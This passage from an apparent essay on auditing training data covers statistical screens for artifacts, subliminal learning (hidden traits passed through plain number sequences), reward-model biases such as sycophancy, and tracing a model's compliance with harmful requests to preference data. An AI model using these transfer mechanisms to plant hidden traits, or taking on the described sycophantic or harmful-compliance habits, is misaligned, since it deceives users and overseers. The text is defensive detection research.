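Some rare triples could still reach significance, though. Three independent features that each occur in 100 of 10,000 documents would all occur together in 0.01 documents on average. If six documents contain all three, the p-value is about 9×10⁻¹⁶, which is significant even after correction for 39 trillion tests. Each pair would share only about seven documents, with a p-value of about 6×10⁻⁵, so a strict screen of pairs would miss the triple. A small set of documents written from one template could produce this pattern.

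An auditor can skip triples that are too rare to reach significance. The auditor could also shorten the search by combining only features that have an association of their own, but this would miss the XOR pattern. Lin (2024), in *Searching for gene-gene interactions through variance quantitative trait loci*, makes the same objection to searching for interactions only among variants with known effects.

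### What the search for gene interactions has found

In genetics, a search for interactions tests pairs of variants, with the trait as the third feature. Half a million variants form about 125 billion pairs. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, report that software for testing every pair has found few interactions, probably because it lacks statistical power.

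Newer methods test whether a variant's effect depends on many other variants taken together, which requires only one test per variant. Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, tested 97 traits this way in about 344,000 people. They found 144 interactions affecting 52 traits, and 81 of the interactions remained significant after they corrected for the number of traits. Follow-up tests identified 38 interactions between two specific variants.

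In 38 of the 144 interactions, the variant had shown no effect on the trait in an ordinary scan, so a search that began with known variants would have missed them. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* (Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2025) did begin with known variants, and found 16 interactions across 53 traits in about 300,000 people.

These are small yields for such large samples, but they are weak evidence of how common interactions are in training data. Most genetic variants have tiny effects, and geneticists expect the interactions between them to be smaller still. In contrast, an instruction to a data-generating model can make a phrase appear every time two conditions are met.

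An interaction can also be false even if it replicates in other datasets. In 2014, Hemani and colleagues reported 30 interactions that affected the activity of 19 genes, and all 30 had replicated in two other datasets. Another team then used more complete DNA sequences and found that none remained significant once the analysis included the single variant most strongly associated with each gene's activity. An unmeasured variant can produce an apparent interaction if it correlates with the combination of two measured variants. Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021) withdrew the paper in *Retraction Note* because their test could produce too many false positives in this situation, although one of the 14 authors disagreed with the retraction.

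In text, a single template for legal checklists that has no latent of its own could make lists and legal questions seem to interact. The interaction would replicate in any data that used the template, so an auditor should read the documents before concluding that the combination matters.

### Features that never reach the test

An SAE trained on chatbot conversations, like Jiang and colleagues', may lack latents for patterns specific to other kinds of text, such as old legal contracts. They also analysed only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of the service they used, so their analysis excludes patterns that appear only in longer documents. Even a suitable latent can fail to fire on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead, a problem called feature absorption.

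Other tools have narrower vocabularies, such as the surface patterns of Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, which found nothing in one subset of RewardBench 2.

Reducing features to present or absent can hide an association between their amounts. Sugiyama and Borgwardt illustrate this with two plots, one of two features that clearly correlate and one of two that do not. After they split each feature into high and low values at its median, both plots have the same number of points that are high on both features.

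Filters can remove an artifact even when the vocabulary expresses it. In SNLI, a similarity filter might well discard the pair "mentions of dogs" and "mentions of cats" as obvious, because the two descriptions are similar in meaning. A minimum frequency threshold removes rare triggers, and a maximum frequency threshold removes phrases that appear in nearly every document.

Dropping the maximum would not help with a phrase that appears in every document, because a feature that never varies cannot be associated with anything. If every answer in a dataset begins with "Certainly!", a model will probably learn to begin that way, but no co-occurrence screen can flag it. The auditor has to compare the dataset with another one. Jiang and colleagues do this in a separate analysis, subtracting the frequency of each latent in one dataset from its frequency in another. They found that the share of answers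 with stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" inserted was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B, than for Vicuna.

### Features that avoid each other

An artifact can also consist of two features that rarely or never occur together. An annotator who writes "nobody" and omits full stops creates a negative association between "nobody" and full stops. A screen that reports only high NPMI scores will miss this association unless the vocabulary includes a feature for the missing full stop.

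Reporting low scores as well would catch some of these cases, but it is hard to detect that two uncommon features occur together less often than chance. Two independent features that each occur in 100 of 10,000 documents have a 36% chance of never occurring in the same document. Each feature would have to occur in about 5% of the documents for zero overlap to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

A pairwise screen misses anything that is absent from the whole dataset, because there is nothing to count. For example, if no answer in a dataset expresses uncertainty, a model trained on it may learn not to express uncertainty either. An auditor will notice the gap only by checking for things that a good dataset should contain.

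### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's trait from data that would look normal even to a careful reader. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to name owls as its favourite animal.

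*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a Qwen model told to favour Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. However, some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that abilities such as letter counting can transfer too, although the result depends on the exact setup.

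The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. It can occur when they don't, but it is usually small. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small Pythia models and counted the students that preferred the target animal more than every control student did. With the same starting model, 97% of students did, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

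Transfer also depends on the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits researchers could not induce by directly adjusting the model's activations did not transfer through the numbers either.

Researchers have disagreed about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that restricts how a model's weights can change. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (a higher rank loosens the restriction) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before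 training.

In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they chose the best learning rate for each LoRA rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. With the same 25,800 examples, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. Restricting the weights in other ways also strengthened the effect, as did using more distinct examples. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so the effect is not unique to LoRA.

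A co-occurrence screen is poorly suited to finding such a trait. If one teacher wrote the whole dataset, its influence is present in every document, like the answers that all begin with "Certainly!". The signal also may not lie in pairs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers, which removed any relationship between one number and the next. After this change, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo models, where the order or context of the numbers seems to matter more.

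Comparing the data with numbers from an ordinary model might reveal the difference in frequencies. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of sequence apart, and it scored 0.53, against 0.5 for guessing. They concluded that the two were not meaningfully separable, which is true of a single sequence. But a score of 0.53 on 2,000 new sequences of each kind would be more than three standard errors above chance, so two large datasets could still differ detectably.

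The model can help find the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a Qwen model most likely to produce the numbers in a dataset. They first optimized a prompt made of raw numerical inputs instead of words, then asked the model to put it into words and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. The method also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student's preferences. The check is promising, but an auditor would need access to a suitable model and a separate optimization for each suspect dataset.

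*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that data with little effect alone can matter in combination with other data. Detecting every dataset that is harmful on its own might therefore not be enough.

### Planting artifacts to measure sensitivity

The power calculations above assume that the screen detects every feature perfectly and that no filter removes the pair. To find out what a real screen can detect, an auditor should plant known artifacts in copies of the dataset and report the share recovered:

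1. Choose several kinds of artifact, including common features with a moderate association, formatting, similar concepts, features that avoid each other and combinations of three.
2. Plant each kind at several strengths and frequencies, preferably by editing real documents, so that the planted ones do not stand out in other ways.
3. Run the whole procedure, including the filters and the human review, without telling the reviewers what was planted.
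4. Run it on the original dataset too, so that the screen gets no credit for associations that were already there.

Planting associations of different strengths shows how recovery falls as an association weakens, which Jiang and colleagues' planted texts could not show. If an auditor planted 20 artifacts for each row of the power table, a perfect detector with the strict threshold would on average recover none from the first two rows, about four from the third and nearly all from the fourth. A real screen will probably recover fewer, and the difference shows how many are lost because of its latents and filters.

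The report should give the number planted as well as the share found. If a screen recovers all 20 planted artifacts of one kind, its true recovery rate for that kind could still be as low as 86%, and if it recovers none, the rate could be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% limits). These figures apply only to artifacts like the planted ones. An auditor worried about subliminal learning could add text from a model with a known preference. If the screen misses that text, an empty result on the real data is no reason to rule out a hidden trait.

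## From an association in the data to a habit of the model

An association that has passed every check so far still leaves two causal questions: what in the making of the data produced it, and whether a model trained on the data relies on it. A formatting instruction put "I hope it is correct" into Tulu-3's training data, and the model then picked up the phrase, so both questions have answers in that case. Usually an auditor can answer at most one. SNLI's workers may have linked "a cat" with contradiction without any model using the link, and a model may respond strongly to a feature only weakly associated with its training labels.

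### Shuffled genes and edited texts

In family studies, random inheritance gives geneticists a natural experiment on what causes a trait, although it shuffles whole stretches of DNA rather than single variants.

Text has no such shuffle, but an experimenter can make a copy of a text that differs in one feature, which a geneticist cannot do with a person. Giving both versions to a model shows whether the feature changes its output.

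Such an edit doesn't show how the association got into the data. To find out, an auditor would have to change how people or models produce the data, for example by generating the same maths problems with and without the instruction about the final sentence. This is cheap if a language model wrote the data and expensive if crowd workers did. To test whether the data causes the model's habit, the auditor can change part of the data and retrain the model.

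### Removing a pattern from the text

UNMASK's discovery and retest stages had left ten patterns for MultiNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether two classifiers trained on MultiNLI, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, used them. Gardner and colleagues had tested single words with no context, but here the classifiers read whole examples:

1. For each pattern, the system looks at examples that have the pattern but not the label associated with it. It continues only if the classifier wrongly chooses that label more often there than in examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers.
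2. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the two sentences.
3. A program checks that the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
4. The classifier reads the original and the edited version, and the system calculates

   Δp = p(associated label, edited text) − p(associated label, original text).

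5. The pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Each model used the same patterns with all three random seeds. The table shows seven of the patterns.

| Pattern | Odds ratio in the data | Edited pairs | Average Δp for BERT (points) | Used by |
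|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
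| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Neither classifier was found to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. The conclusion is sensible, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. Its average drop of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation words, which counted as used, but negation had 421 edited pairs and this pattern had 27. With so few pairs, an effect of this size would pass the 0.01 threshold only about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2, so nobody yet knows whether BERT uses the pattern.

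The pattern with "there" and "no" supports the conclusion better. On the same 78 edited pairs, BERT's t-statistic was −3.13 and RoBERTa's was −0.11.

### What else the edits change

An edit that slightly changes the meaning can look like evidence of reliance. When a reviewer checked 50 of the edited MultiNLI pairs, 45 clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline, such as one where "never" became "rarely". If 10% of edits turned a contradiction or an entailment into a neutral pair, even a perfect classifier would lower its probability for the old label by about 10 points on average, as much as most of the drops in the table.

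RoBERTa is a partial control because it was tested on the same edits. Faulty edits should affect both classifiers, so they are unlikely to explain a large drop for BERT and none for RoBERTa. They could explain more of the result for word overlap, where both classifiers had a t-statistic of −4.84. Yet the two differ greatly on HANS, a test set built to mislead models that rely on overlap. In pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. An edit that leaves only two shared words may simply make an entailment harder to recognize.

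The classifiers had also seen the original examples in training but not the edited ones, which could make them more confident about the originals. Control edits that change a similar amount of text but leave the pattern in place would show how much this matters.

The program checks only for listed words, so it can miss a concept expressed in other words. In the paper's example, GPT-4o rewrote a sentence saying that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because no one knows" the style. The new sentence said that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed.

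That edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, so each could be credited with the whole change in probability. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are therefore upper limits on what each pattern contributes. For CivilComments, the dataset of internet comments, they also tried removing one pattern at a time. BERT had seemed to use all ten patterns, but interjections no longer passed in this test.

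BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. They were a reasonable choice for checking the method because earlier research had established which shortcuts each one uses, but the results are weak evidence of which artifacts a current language model would learn from the same data.

### Do classifiers ignore sentiment words?

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where they expected the last stage to find nothing. The earlier stages had selected ten patterns for each, mostly lists of words like "terrible" and "superb", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test. BERT used none of them, and the average changes were only 0.3 and 0.7 points. They take this as confirmation that the test filters out correlations the model has learned not to use.

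BERT probably doesn't ignore these words, since it classified 92% of IMDB reviews correctly. The edits had to keep each review as positive or negative as before, so GPT-4o had to leave or add other words that expressed the same opinion. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens and usually contain many such words. The result shows that BERT does not depend on one particular word when others express the same opinion. In a separate experiment, the team erased the information about the eight patterns from BERT's internal activity, and accuracy fell to 72%. This method removes more than individual words, but the drop suggests that BERT uses this kind of information.

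UNMASK only removes patterns, and removal can understate how much a model relies on them. In an older experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 IMDB reviews that contained a rating, such as 8/10, and edited the rating. Deleting it changed BERT's prediction for 9% of the reviews, while replacing it with its opposite, so that a 1 became a 9, changed the prediction for 34%. After a deletion, the rest of the review still supports the same answer, whereas an opposite rating gives the classifier conflicting evidence.

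In toxic comments, by contrast, removing the CivilComments pattern of insults like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability for the toxic label by 67 points, the largest change for any pattern. These insults express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a low opinion of a film. The test's outcome therefore depends on how much other evidence the edited text contains, not only on whether the pattern is an artifact.

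The result for film reviews is still useful, because a word whose removal makes no difference is unlikely to need repair. But it hardly tests whether the method can distinguish features the classifier uses from those it doesn't. One could test that by planting an artifact in the training data of one classifier and not another, then giving both the same edited texts. The method should flag the artifact only in the first classifier.

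### Edits on reward models and large language models

Since 2025, several teams have run such tests on reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had a language model rewrite each answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. The reward models compared the two rewritten versions, so any changes that rewriting always causes should largely cancel out.

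Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. But the reward models' preferences matched people's fairly well on lists, which people also like, and badly on jargon. Ranking these associations by size would therefore have put lists first, even though jargon was the more serious problem.

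This comparison does not prove that the reward models learned to favour jargon from the preference data. They could have learned it from the language models they were built on. The team also fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell substantially for jargon and vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. New data can evidently change what a reward model favours, but this does not show where the original preference came from.

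Inserting a fixed phrase is cleaner than rewriting because every other word stays the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. Hedging the correct answer this way reduced five reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average. They also used a language model to expand correct maths solutions from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the long versions, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong solution above a long correct one. A test that looked only for a preference for longer answers would have missed this penalty. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove a bias towards length and may have overcorrected.

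A stricter test requires an effect in both directions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, then added the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved as predicted for only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations, depending on the reward model, and for 38% to 48% of explanations from smaller models trained on the results of such tests. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% of explanations would pass. A plausible explanation is therefore much weaker evidence that a feature affects the score than a successful edit is.

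*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to seven language models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions, with a correction for multiple tests. A language model suggested possible biases and wrote versions of each input with and without the relevant feature. The search found known biases, such as gender and race, and new ones, such as Spanish fluency and formal writing, that did not appear in the models' reasoning. Because the search starts from the models' behaviour, it can find biases that no screen of the data has flagged, but it cannot show which data caused them.

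### Removing data and retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a habit of the language model OLMo 2 7B to its training data. After a stage of training on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, the model began to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused such requests before this stage.

To find the cause, the team compared the model's internal activity for harmful answers with its activity for refusals. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The team retrained the model after three kinds of change:

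| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

This is strong evidence that the preference data caused much of the habit. Removing whole sources worked best, but this method requires a record of which model wrote each answer.

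Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got much weaker results with OLMo 3 7B. They studied seven habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to rank about 25,000 training examples by their likely influence on each habit, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For almost every habit except refusing harmful requests, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", but removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model use such phrases less. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

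The ranking methods did work in some tests. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model ranked highest reduced this to zero, while random removal reduced it only to 13.9%. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise tested its rankings by retraining on small datasets known to cause misalignment. Training on a full dataset of insecure code gave a score of about 1% for "evil" answers, while training on only the most influential examples gave about 10%.

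OLMo 3 had likely learned most of the habits before the stage that Rosser and Lee changed, which would explain the failures. Its earlier training data included Tulu-3's, and fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, on about 1% of the usual data, so full training might give different results. Still, an auditor who removes an artifact from one stage and sees no change in the habit cannot conclude that the model never learned the habit from data.

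Habits can also begin with a reward instead of a dataset. In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models had started to mention goblins so often. A reward meant to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words, according to its report *Where the goblins came from*. GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins even more often without the personality. A screen of the training data might have found a link between goblins and "Nerdy" prompts, but explaining the link would have required records of the training process.

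### What the tests cost

| Test | Cost | What a clear positive result establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert or delete a fixed phrase | Little more than running the model | The model responds to that phrase | Whether it responds to other wordings, and where the habit came from |
| Have a language model edit the feature | About $7 for UNMASK's ten MultiNLI patterns | The model responds to the feature or to something that changed with it | Where the habit came from |
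| Rank training examples by influence | $30 to $500 for Goodfire's 378,000 pairs | Which examples to try removing | Whether removing them changes the model |
| Change the data and retrain | One training run per version and random seed | The changed data contributed to the habit | Why the data had the feature |
| Produce the data again with one step changed | A few prompts for generated data, or a new round of crowd work | That step produced the association | Whether a model uses it |

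Predicting the effect of data without training on it could save money. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used the dataset and the model's internal activity to predict how one stage of OLMo 3's training would change the model's values. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. That is good enough to help choose which data to investigate, but not to replace retraining.

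The difference in cost matters most when a screen flags many pairs. At UNMASK's prices, edits for 1,000 pairs would cost about $700. Retraining without each association in turn, using three random seeds each time, would take 3,000 runs, plus three on the original data for comparison. The edit tests would also need a correction for multiple testing.
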